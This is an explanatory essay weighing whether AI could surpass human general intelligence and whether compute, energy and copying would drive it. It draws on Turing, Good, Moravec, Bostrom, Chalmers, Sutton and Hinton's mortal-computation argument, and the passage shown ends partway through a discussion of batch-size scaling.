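# Whether artificial intelligence could exceed human intelligence in general, and whether compute and energy are what would let it

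## What the question asks and how the argument runs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do what people need intelligence to do, such as using language, proving theorems or planning a journey. Since the early days of electronic computers, some researchers have expected such machines to become more intelligent than the people who build them. The usual argument is that the brain is a physical organ that works on some set of principles, and a machine could work on the same ones. The machine could also be much larger than a brain and use much more energy, because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on food. With enough extra calculation and energy, it should become more intelligent than any person.

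The argument has three premises:

1. A machine can run the principles that make brains intelligent.
2. More computation on those principles gives more intelligence.
3. Machines can get far more computation and energy than a brain.

The conclusion is that machines can become more intelligent than people.

The word "principles" is deliberately broad. It covers whatever enables the brain to learn and handle information, so a person can accept premise 1 without thinking that a machine must imitate individual neurons. Premise 2 is narrower than it may seem, because faster hardware doesn't make every program more intelligent. A payroll program on a computer a million times faster would only produce payslips sooner.

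Critics mostly challenge one premise at a time. Those who say that intelligence has no agreed definition, or is not a single quantity, challenge premise 2, and the conclusion too, because "more intelligence" means little without a scale to measure it on. Others think that machines lack something, perhaps understanding, a body, or the ability to learn from a few examples. Those who think no machine could ever have it deny premise 1, while those who think a machine could have it, but not through size alone, deny premise 2. Those who expect electricity or chips to run out first deny premise 3.

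Someone can grant all three premises without accepting the conclusion, because premise 2 doesn't specify how much intelligence the extra computation adds. Ability might rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in computation, or it might approach a limit. If that limit is below human level, no amount of electricity will let the machine exceed human intelligence. Defenders of the argument reply that a machine that really ran the brain's principles, with as much computation as a brain, would already match a person. It would then have to be a coincidence that ability stopped rising at just the amount of computation a brain performs. This is a good reply, but it only covers machines that run those principles as well as the brain does. For any other machine, researchers would have to measure how steeply ability rises with computation.

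### The vocabulary of computing

Most leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. The stored numbers are called weights, and a large network can have hundreds of billions of them. Training sets the weights. The network makes a prediction about some data, a procedure measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats a huge number of times. The result is a model, and running it, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. A user can also use extra inference on a hard problem by letting the model reason for longer, search among options or make many attempts, which researchers call test-time compute.

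Compute is the amount of calculation done or available. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as one addition or one multiplication, and measure its rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Similarly, power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts, and energy is the total used, measured in joules or kilowatt-hours. A 1,000-watt heater running for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules.

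Another important term in the argument is effective compute, which means compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Programmers keep finding methods that reach the same result with less calculation, and a method that needs half the calculation is worth as much as doubling the number of chips. *From AGI to ASI*, a long study from Google DeepMind (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. This comes from multiplying yearly factors of about 1.5 for the computation a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for better algorithms, and rounding the product, 11.25, down to ten. The study warns that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound.

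### Could, will, and why

People who say that machines will surpass us may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often gives little support to the others.

The claim that machines could in principle exceed people is about what physics and logic allow, so decades of failed attempts would hardly weaken it. Whether machines will exceed people is a forecast that also depends on money, law and whether anyone still wants to build them. Readers easily confuse the two, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) shows. In the abstract, he said he would give the case for believing that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. Ten years later, he added a postscript explaining that he had chosen the word "case" carefully and that, all things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

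The remaining claim, that compute or energy will be the reason, can be false even if machines do surpass people. They might do so because somebody discovers a far better way of learning that runs on a modest computer. The growth figures from Genewein and colleagues already suggest a mixed answer. Counted in doublings, better algorithms supply a little under half of the yearly growth in effective compute, more than either cheaper hardware or higher spending does alone. So a person who credits "compute" with the progress of the last decade may unknowingly be crediting better algorithms.

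### What it would mean to exceed people in general

The words "in general" exclude systems that surpass humans in only one domain. A pocket calculator is better than any person at arithmetic, but no one considers it more intelligent than a person. For the same reason, Genewein and colleagues exclude even AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

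The remaining question is which people to compare the machine with, and the possible answers differ widely. Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. This standard is more demanding than it sounds because it sets a minimum across a wide range of tasks. Current systems are already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so, as Genewein and colleagues point out, a machine that reached the median on its weakest tasks would be superhuman at many of the others.

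Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system far above human ability in virtually all domains. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best individual human minds in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. He explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain in many areas, such as holding a conversation.

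Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar. Their ASI has to outdo groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts get only the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010, because if they could use any tool, they could first build an ASI and then hand it the problem. A machine that beats every living specialist at their own subject might satisfy Bostrom's definition and still fall well short of this one. People who argue about whether AI "exceeds human intelligence" often have different definitions in mind.

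Machines could also clear a bar in different ways. In his later book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three forms.

- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. An exam candidate who gets a week where everyone else gets an hour has a small taste of it.
- Collective superintelligence comes from many minds working together so well that the whole far outstrips any existing group across many general fields. An aircraft manufacturer, which builds airliners that no one engineer could design, is a weak and narrow version.
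- Quality superintelligence is no faster than a person, necessarily, but thinks better. One adult can work out whether a household can afford its mortgage. A hundred four-year-olds cannot, however long they have.

The three forms of superintelligence depend on the premises to different degrees. Once a program with human ability exists, faster chips make it faster and more chips allow more copies, so speed and collective superintelligence need little beyond premises 1 and 3. Copies still have to coordinate, though, and some work, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, does not speed up when the thinking does. Only quality superintelligence needs premise 2 at full strength, so the case for a single system is harder to make. This may be why Genewein and colleagues qualify their conclusion. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, "at least not when considering"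 collectives and organisations of AI systems.

### Where the argument came from

In about 1951, Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He argued that engineers could build machines that imitate the human mind very closely, and he expected them to learn from experience under a teacher, much as a child does. Once machines had begun to think, he said, they would probably soon surpass human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He thus hinted that machines would have advantages of a kind that no person has.

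I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". This mechanism depends on ingenuity, but Good also proposed one that depends on hardware. He was answering B. V. Bowden, who had remarked on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that a machine of average human intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that whoever could build one could get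 ultraintelligence for double the cost. This is premise 2 with a cost estimate added, and Good had no measurements to support it. He wrote that computers would probably become about a million times faster than the brain, but that the brain does vastly more at once. The machine would therefore probably need to work in parallel on a huge scale, and he assumed that it would contain an artificial neural network.

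The roboticist Hans Moravec made the amount of computation central to the case. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared AI with the history of flight. Birds and insects had shown that flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines found it very hard, while with enough power "a shingle will fly". He estimated that the computers of the day fell short of the brain by a factor of about a million, and he blamed that gap for the field's disappointing progress. He thought AI still needed ideas, and that more power would help researchers find them by letting them try schemes that were then impractical, compare them by experiment and learn from the results. This means that better algorithms are partly a product of compute.

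Moravec's supervisor John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, doubted the paper's conclusions in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he believed that the computers of 1976 could achieve it if programmed well enough. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls him joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy accepted that machines could match people but rejected the claim that compute was the main thing missing, although he allowed that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

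*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) later offered evidence from Moravec's own field, matching each advance in thirty years of computer vision to the hardware it took. One million instructions per second was enough to follow a white line, ten million to follow a complicated patch of grey, and a hundred million to follow a road. The pattern supports him, but it covers only tasks that researchers had already found out how to do, so it cannot show that faster machines will also make the next task possible.

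Bostrom combined these arguments but treated hardware and software as separate questions. He used a range of estimates of the brain's computing power to ask when computers would match it, then asked where the programs would come from. He also noted that an AI of human ability would get faster with every new generation of chips even if nobody improved the program, and he called the result "weak superintelligence". In a 2005 postscript, he recorded that the fastest supercomputer had passed his lower estimate for the brain, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. This is evidence against the view that hardware is sufficient, though Moravec had already offered an explanation in 1998. He argued that owners of such machines would not use them to imitate a person, and that AI research would have to wait until the computing power became affordable.

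On software, Bostrom expected neuroscience to supply the brain's learning rules, perhaps by 2012. He had little hope for backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how to adjust each weight in a neural network, because it was biologically unrealistic and, he thought, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers have since used backpropagation and the extra compute to train the largest models, so premise 1 cannot rest on the assumption that today's machines learn as brains do.

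## The case that machines can run more of what brains run

### The brain as an existence proof

A simpler argument for premise 1 doesn't depend on how today's machines learn. Brains are physical objects and they are intelligent, so some arrangement of matter can produce intelligence. Defenders of premise 1 call this an existence proof, because one working example shows that a thing is possible. The human brain weighs less than 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, the figure the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives in *A Better Lesson* (2019).

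The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, breaks the argument into three steps. The human brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ seem to. Engineers will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its inner workings closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. An emulation that behaved like a human brain would be an AI.

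Critics have attacked each step. Roger Penrose argued that no computer could emulate human thought, because the brain relies on quantum processes that follow no algorithm. Chalmers replies that if the brain uses unusual physics, engineers could build a machine that uses it too, even if that machine isn't an ordinary computer. John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. Chalmers sets this worry aside by measuring intelligence only by what a system does. He thinks the most important objection is that something non-physical helps run the brain. He sees little evidence for this, but doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

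His reply to Penrose protects premise 1 but weakens the case that more compute would be enough. If intelligence needed a quantum process that ordinary chips lack, buying more of those chips would not bring it closer, and FLOP would be the wrong thing to count.

Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. An opponent can answer that evolution was enormously lucky, or that its history was too complicated to repeat. The technology writer Kevin Kelly raises a separate objection on his blog, The Technium, where he contends that cost will constrain any attempt to emulate human thinking in other materials. The existence proof doesn't rebut this, because it shows what living tissue can do on 20 watts, not how much power silicon would need.

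### Why evolution's result need not be the maximum

The existence of human brains shows only that human-level intelligence is possible. Those who think machines could go further argue that nothing required evolution to produce the best possible brain. AISafety.info, an educational website about the risks of AI, describes humans as "just the first generally intelligent system that worked". Evolution cannot plan ahead, and it works under constraints that engineers don't share.

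Evolution also didn't select people for the work they now do. The AI researcher Richard Ngo points out in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) that almost all the training people got from evolution and childhood was for tasks other than their adult jobs. They do those jobs by reusing older, very general skills, such as noticing what different situations have in common. Ngo uses this to explain how general ability can arise from training on something else. It also suggests that there is room for improvement, since no brain evolved specifically for mathematics or engineering.

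Physics also seems to allow far more computation than emulating a brain would require. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites an estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could in theory perform 10^40 operations per second. The highest figure he gives for emulating a brain in real time is 10^25 FLOP/s. The units aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters.

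There could be room for more computation without room for more intelligence. Chalmers considers whether people are already as intelligent as any system could be, or are at a local maximum, where smarter systems are possible but no easy path leads to them from ours. He finds neither very plausible. A local maximum is more plausible than he suggests, because evolution moves in small steps and tends to get stuck where every small step makes things worse. But this is mostly a problem for evolution, since engineers can abandon a design and start again from a different one.

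### The limits on a brain, one by one

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists many ways digital minds could outdo biological ones, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. The limits on biological minds that matter most are food, skull size, slow nerves, short lives and the impossibility of copying a person.

Food limits how much energy an animal's brain can use. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or about 410 kilocalories a day, which is perhaps a fifth of what an adult eats. An animal whose brain used ten times as much would need to eat over 4,000 kilocalories a day for its brain alone. A machine draws on the electricity grid, so food doesn't limit it, although it may need far more energy than a brain for the same work. Brooks estimated that the computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts just for driving.

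Machines can have more parts to compute with than brains can, because brain size is more tightly limited. A baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal, and a larger brain would also take longer to develop and be harder to cool. A computer can fill a warehouse, and its owners can connect it to computers in other warehouses. The evidence on brain size bears on whether more parts make a mind more intelligent.

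A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through about two billion cycles in the same time. Anything a person does in under a second can thus involve only about a hundred sequential steps, and the brain makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. Nerve signals also travel at no more than 120 metres per second, compared with 300 million for light. Bostrom calculates that if any two parts of a brain are to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, the brain can be no larger than about 0.11 cubic metres, whereas an electronic machine could be as big as a dwarf planet. A human brain takes up little more than a thousandth of a cubic metre, so by this calculation it could be much larger before the delay became a problem.

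A machine avoids both kinds of slowness, but it is unclear by how much. Processors cycle ten million times as often as neurons fire, but one event in a neuron may take many operations on a chip, and a chip that simulates billions of neurons must process many of them in turn. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives an example in which a thousand transistor operations do the work of one neural event. If the chip performs a billion operations a second and a neuron fires a hundred times a second, the machine would still be 10,000 times faster. The thousand is only an illustration, though, and nobody has measured the actual number for a whole mind.

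Brains tire after a few hours and start to decay after a few decades, and a lifetime's expertise is lost with them. Chips fail too, but a program can outlast them because its operators can save its state and load it onto new chips.

The largest difference may be that programs can be copied. A person takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive, and Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising an American child to 18. The child inherits nothing that its parents learned. Anyone with enough spare hardware can copy a trained program, including everything it has learned, in the time it takes to copy a file. The copies can then share what each of them goes on to learn, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton centres his version of the argument on this sharing.

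All these ways around the brain's limits come from running on digital hardware, and a bigger budget extends most of them. Bostrom and Sotala also expect digital minds to rewrite their own algorithms, design new mental faculties and exchange skills like files. These advantages are less certain because, as Sotala notes, nearly all of them depend on somebody being able to understand and modify the mind. If intelligence turns out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving it could be slow and difficult.

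### Advantages that grow with compute

Escaping a biological limit might give a machine only a one-time gain, so Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that keep growing as computers get faster or more numerous. Two are copying and the sharing of experience, and the other four concern what a single system can do.

- Input and output speed. A large language model, which is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, can take in several books in seconds. With suitable sensors and motors, a machine could interact with the physical world at a high rate too.
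- Thinking speed. Extra compute can make each step faster, so that a long chain of reasoning finishes sooner, or it can let the system pursue more lines of thought at once. A person who wants to think more about a problem has to spend longer on it. Genewein and colleagues expect a major advantage here even if the returns diminish.
- Working memory. People can keep only four or five items in mind at a time, by Bostrom's figure, so they work through a complicated relationship piece by piece. He thinks a machine with a larger working memory might grasp the whole of it at once, though he warns against comparing human memory directly with a computer's. Today's models have also memorised large parts of the internet.
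- Substrate independence. A program isn't tied to the computer it runs on. Its operators can move it to a faster or more efficient one, or spread it across several.

Substrate independence matters most to premise 3. New chips give people a better tool but leave their brains unchanged, while an AI system can itself run on the new chips. This is why Genewein and colleagues expect faster computers to help people somewhat and AI systems disproportionately.

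Genewein and colleagues also concede some disadvantages. Analogue computing, which works with continuously varying signals rather than digits, could in principle use less energy, and digital machines have to convert signals whenever they deal with the physical world. Another possible disadvantage comes from N. Lawrence, who argues that slow communication made people intelligent. People can think far more than they can say or hear, so they have to build compact models of the world and of other minds to predict, plan and make themselves understood. A machine that can transfer everything may never need such models, and so may never learn to form them. If Lawrence is right, the first advantage in the list is partly a handicap. Genewein and colleagues answer that AI models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human abstractions, but they say it is unclear whether this is enough.

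These advantages, together with the theory of ideal learning machines, are why they think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least when AI systems work in groups. They expect any ceiling to come from diminishing returns or from hard limits on effective compute. The list of advantages alone doesn't show how high that ceiling would be.

### Chalmers's argument from an extendible method

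All of this leaves a gap between matching people and surpassing them. Chalmers tries to close it without any measurements. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. An extendible method is one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. The argument then runs:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
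2. If an extendible method produces AI, we will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. So if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, unless something such as a war or a decision to stop prevents it.

Chalmers says that steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition, which would leave only step 1 to support, but step 3 does not quite follow. The definition guarantees only a more intelligent system, whereas AI+ has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent person. A method might produce systems slightly more intelligent than an average person and then stop improving. So the argument works only if people can extend the method far enough to reach AI+.

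Step 1 is not trivial either, because some methods of producing intelligence aren't extendible, meaning that improving the method doesn't produce greater intelligence. Chalmers gives the example of biological reproduction, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent babies. He says the same of brain emulation, because a more accurate emulation of a person is still only as intelligent as that person. He thinks direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution (breeding programs by variation and selection) probably are extendible. If emulation came first, he expects it would soon help researchers find an extendible method.

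However, Chalmers counts any easy improvement as an extension, including a better algorithm. The claim that compute will be the reason machines surpass us needs a narrower test, which is whether a route improves with more hardware alone.

| Route to human-level intelligence | What extra hardware adds | What greater intelligence would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Biological reproduction | Nothing | Genetic engineering, for example |
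| Brain emulation | Speed and copies | Changes to the emulated brain |
| Direct programming | Speed, and better answers where the program works by search | Usually a better program |
| Machine learning | Larger networks and longer training | Suitable data, and perhaps better algorithms |
| Artificial evolution | More candidates and more generations | A test that reliably rewards intelligence |

Only machine learning and artificial evolution turn hardware into ability fairly directly, and even they need something for the hardware to work on. Brain emulation has the strongest claim to running the principles that make brains intelligent, because it copies them, but adding hardware gives only a faster emulated person or more emulated people. An emulation could still be a starting point. Bostrom suggests adding neurons to one area of an emulated cortex to see what happens, which would be far harder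 in a living brain.

The leading systems of 2026 come from machine learning, a method that can produce more capable systems as hardware improves. In 2010, however, Chalmers wrote that software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. His argument gives much stronger support to the claim that machines could surpass people than to the claim that compute will be the reason.

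### The bitter lesson

Support for that stronger claim comes from engineering. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He thinks this is because computation keeps getting cheaper. Over the few years of a typical project, researchers have a roughly fixed amount of computation, so they improve their systems by building in what human experts know. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the hand-built ones.

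Sutton gives four cases. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, learned networks replaced programs that researchers had written to look for edges and simple shapes. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because the winning approach was usually not the one researchers wanted to win.

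Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get, which makes premise 2 more specific. His view also helps interpret premise 1. He thinks the contents of a mind are far too complicated for anyone to write down, so engineers should build in only the methods for discovering such contents. On this view, a machine has to share the brain's ability to learn but doesn't need a copy of what any brain knows.

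Brooks replied a week later that these systems still rely on human ingenuity, but in different places. The networks that label images succeed partly because people designed their first layers to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the network, plan its training and assemble the examples. Sutton partly concedes the point when he writes that modern vision networks keep "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", the same features Brooks has in mind. They disagree mainly about how much such design matters. Sotala cites a figure suggesting that it can matter a great deal. Between 1988 and 2003, performance on a standard production-planning problem improved by a factor of 43 million, with hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. This doesn't refute Sutton, who favours better general methods and objects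 to hand-coded knowledge, but it does mean that computation needn't account for the larger part of the gain.

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that Sutton's lesson keeps proving right but asks for which problems it holds. In all of Sutton's cases, a system's builders can tell quite easily whether it has won the game, transcribed the word or named the object. Search and learning both depend on such a signal of success. Those cases provide much less evidence about work where nobody can quickly score the result, such as choosing which scientific question to pursue for ten years.

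### One hundred times faster, in one thousand copies

An example shows the difference between more computation and more intelligence. Suppose engineers build a system that thinks exactly as well as a competent scientist, then run 1,000 copies of it, each 100 times faster than a person. This takes 100,000 times as much computation as running one copy at human speed. If the hardware were as efficient as a brain, it would draw two megawatts.

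A person who takes an hour to read a research paper, and reads for 2,000 hours a year, would need 50 years to read 100,000 papers. The 1,000 copies would finish in an hour, with each reading 100 papers at 36 seconds per paper. Over a year, they would do 100,000 years' worth of thinking, as much as 10,000 people in a decade. That many hours would reach the lower end of the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence, but to meet the standard the copies would also have to do better work than the experts on virtually every kind of task.

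Speed and copies are not interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, uses the example of looking up a fact. A person who ran ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the size of the effect. If a fraction f of a job can be divided among n workers, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

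1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

With 1,000 copies, a job that is 90% divisible gets done only 9.9 times faster, and one that is 99% divisible gets done 91 times faster. Waiting limits the gain from faster thinking in the same way. If a tenth of a project's original schedule is spent letting cells grow in a dish, thinking 100 times faster shortens the whole project by a factor of about nine. Extra copies can still take on a larger version of the problem in the same time, which is often what a researcher wants.

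Many sceptics would grant all of this but deny that the system is more intelligent than a person. Chalmers, who is not a sceptic, stipulates that a gain in speed alone doesn't count as a gain in intelligence. Each copy has the same ideas as the original scientist, only sooner, and if the scientist could never follow a proof, none of the thousand copies could either. Kelly goes further and holds that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, because intelligence has more than one dimension.

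Another objection, which Sotala attributes to Bach, is that companies, churches and governments are already agents more powerful than any individual, and that AI would make them stronger without making them different in kind. Sotala replies that an organisation can add people but can't make them think faster, and that it becomes less efficient as it grows, partly because small groups inside it pursue their own interests. Copies with identical goals might avoid these conflicts, but they would all share any blind spot the original scientist had.

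It is also unclear how much a thousand extra scientists would achieve. One commenter on the reading guide said he had counted the significant advances in four published lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He concluded that adding scientists now accomplishes almost nothing. Other readers thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and one doubted that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s without slowing down. The commenter's informal count is weak evidence, and it doesn't show which explanation is right. But if the number fell because the remaining problems are harder, the copies would face those problems too.

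Defenders can answer that greater speed sometimes improves the quality of thinking. A chess program that runs 100 times faster can look further ahead in the time allowed and so find better moves, and the same applies to other problems that can be solved by search. Similarly, Sotala observes that the core of the human brain has stayed the same while technology and social organisation have improved, so time and cooperation have taken ordinary brains from stone tools to spacecraft. That took thousands of years, and a system running 100 times faster would get through a thousand years of thinking in ten.

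## Hinton's argument that energy buys copying and shared learning

The thousand copies in that example all start with the same knowledge. Geoffrey Hinton considers what happens when identical copies then learn different things. Hinton helped introduce backpropagation and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He thinks digital machines can pool what they learn in a way that people cannot, and that this may soon make them much more intelligent than us. He argues that this advantage requires more energy. Digital computers use far more power than brains, and the extra power lets them compute exactly, which makes identical copies possible.

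### Mortal computation

Hinton described a lower-energy alternative in the last part of *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). On an analogue chip, a voltage can stand for a signal and a conductance (how easily a component lets current through) for the weight that multiplies it. The current is the voltage times the conductance, and currents add where wires meet, so the network's arithmetic takes very little energy. A digital chip represents each number as a string of ones and zeros. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly 256 (16 × 16) single-bit operations, and the transistors need enough power to keep the ones and zeros distinct.

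The drawback is that no two analogue chips are exactly alike. A network can learn to work with the quirks of its own chip, but its weights would then give different answers on another. When the chip fails, everything the network learned is lost. Hinton calls this mortal computation. To pass the knowledge on, engineers have to train a new chip to produce the same outputs as the old one, a method called distillation. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton compares this to education, which he describes as slow and painful.

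Mortal hardware also needs a different way of learning, because backpropagation needs an accurate model of every component the signal passes through. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm doesn't need one. The network processes a real example and then a fake one, and each layer adjusts its own weights to be more active for the real example and less active for the fake. On the small problems Hinton tried, the algorithm was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did slightly worse on new examples.

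Digital computers avoid these problems, but they need more power and more precise manufacturing. Hinton calls a digital model immortal because it can outlive its hardware.

Engineers may not have to choose between low power and copying. A LessWrong user, the gears to ascension (2023), in *Hinton*, argues that most of the energy saving would come from doing calculations where the chip stores its weights, which a chip could do without being mortal. The user also thinks engineers could scan a mortal chip, make a rough copy of its contents and then correct the copy using distillation. These claims are forum comments, not measurements. If they are right, the large amount of energy needed for copying is a feature of present chips and could fall.

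### Hinton's change of view

In 2022, Hinton recommended mortal computation. He wrote that it might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts. ArnoldIT's *Mortal Computation* (2022) quotes him predicting "a completely different type of computer". He had long assumed that making neural networks more like brains would make them better.

By May 2023, Hinton was drawing the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. That month, Hamilton's *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (2023) reported his "serious second thoughts". The summary of his Cambridge lecture, in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), still promises a learning algorithm for analogue hardware, but it concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge than biological computation. The summary of his Toronto lecture that October,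 in University of Toronto's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), omits the algorithm and says that shared learning is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He gave a lecture with the same title at Oxford in February 2024.

Part of Hinton's reason was a comparison he made to *MIT Technology Review* in 2023. He said that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the language models of the time had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 contained hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He inferred that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses.

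This changes what premise 1 means in his version. In WBUR's interview *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), Hinton still describes a neural network as a simulated brain, with pretend neurons and connections that grow stronger or weaker as it learns. The machine shares that principle with the brain but probably uses a different rule to decide which connections to strengthen. So he thinks machines may have a better learning method that needs the power, rather than the brain's own method running on more power.

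The figure of "thousands of times" is about right if it refers to the amount of text. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.6 billion words in 60 years. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 4,000 times as much. That difference weakens the inference about backpropagation, because a model trained on 4,000 times as much text could know more than a person even if it learned less from each page.

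### How copies pool what they learn

Engineers already use shared learning to train large models. They load the same weights onto many machines and repeat the following steps:

1. Each machine takes a different batch of text and measures the model's errors on it.
2. Using backpropagation, each machine calculates how every weight should change to reduce those errors.
3. The machines exchange these proposed changes and average them, weight by weight.
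4. Every machine applies the same average change, so the copies remain identical.

Suppose three copies of a model calculate changes of +0.02, −0.01 and +0.05 to the same weight. All three apply the average, +0.02, so each copy is now influenced by the data the other two processed.

People cannot do this. No two brains have the same wiring, so a connection in one has no exact counterpart in another to average it with. Mortal chips have a similar problem even when their wiring matches, since a change that suits one chip's quirks may not suit another's.

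If the batches are the same size, the average of the proposed changes equals the change one machine would calculate from all the batches together. So the thousand copies learn exactly what one machine running a thousand times as fast would learn from the same text. Copying is a practical way to get that speed, since nobody can make a single chip that fast.

### The bandwidth comparison

According to a viewer's notes on one of his lectures, *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, Hinton estimates that a person conveys about 100 bits of information in a spoken sentence, while digital models can share trillions in one exchange.

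If a model has a trillion weights and each proposed change to a weight is a 16-bit number, one full set of changes comes to 16 trillion bits, as much information as 160 billion sentences of 100 bits each. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds, without stopping, would need about 25,000 years to say that many. A network link that carries 400 billion bits a second could send the whole set in 40 seconds.

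These numbers measure the size of the message, which can be much larger than the amount of new information in it. The copies already have the same weights, so one copy has only the text it has just read to share with the others. If that text is a million words long, with ten words to a sentence, it contains about ten million bits at Hinton's rate of 100 bits a sentence. The 16 trillion bits of changes therefore cannot give the other copies more than about ten million bits of new information about the world.

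The first copy could have sent the text, which would be a far smaller message, but then every other copy would have had to learn from it. When the first copy sends its weight changes instead, the others benefit without repeating that work. A teacher can send a class the book she learned from, but each pupil still has to study it. Sharing weight changes is a real advantage, though it saves compute more than it improves communication.

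### Diminishing returns from more copies

In an essay on mortal computation, the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár questions both the claim about parallel learning and the claim that backpropagation is superior. The mathematics of training gives some support to his doubt about parallel learning.

Averaging helps because each copy's proposed change is noisy. A batch of text may contain too many recipes or too much legal prose, which skews the proposed change. The average over n independent batches has only 1/√n as much noise, so the first few copies help a great deal. Once most of the noise is gone, adding more copies barely changes the average. The model still has to take its steps one after another, because the best direction changes as the weights do.

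McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, describe where this happens with a quantity called the critical batch size. If B is the amount of data the copies process together at each step, and B_crit is the critical batch size, the number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance is roughly

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B),

where S_min is the number of steps needed with unlimited data at each step. The total data needed is B × S. For illustration, suppose that 1,000 copies together process exactly the critical batch size.

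| Copies | Steps needed, as a multiple of the minimum | Data needed, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 1.01 | 101 |

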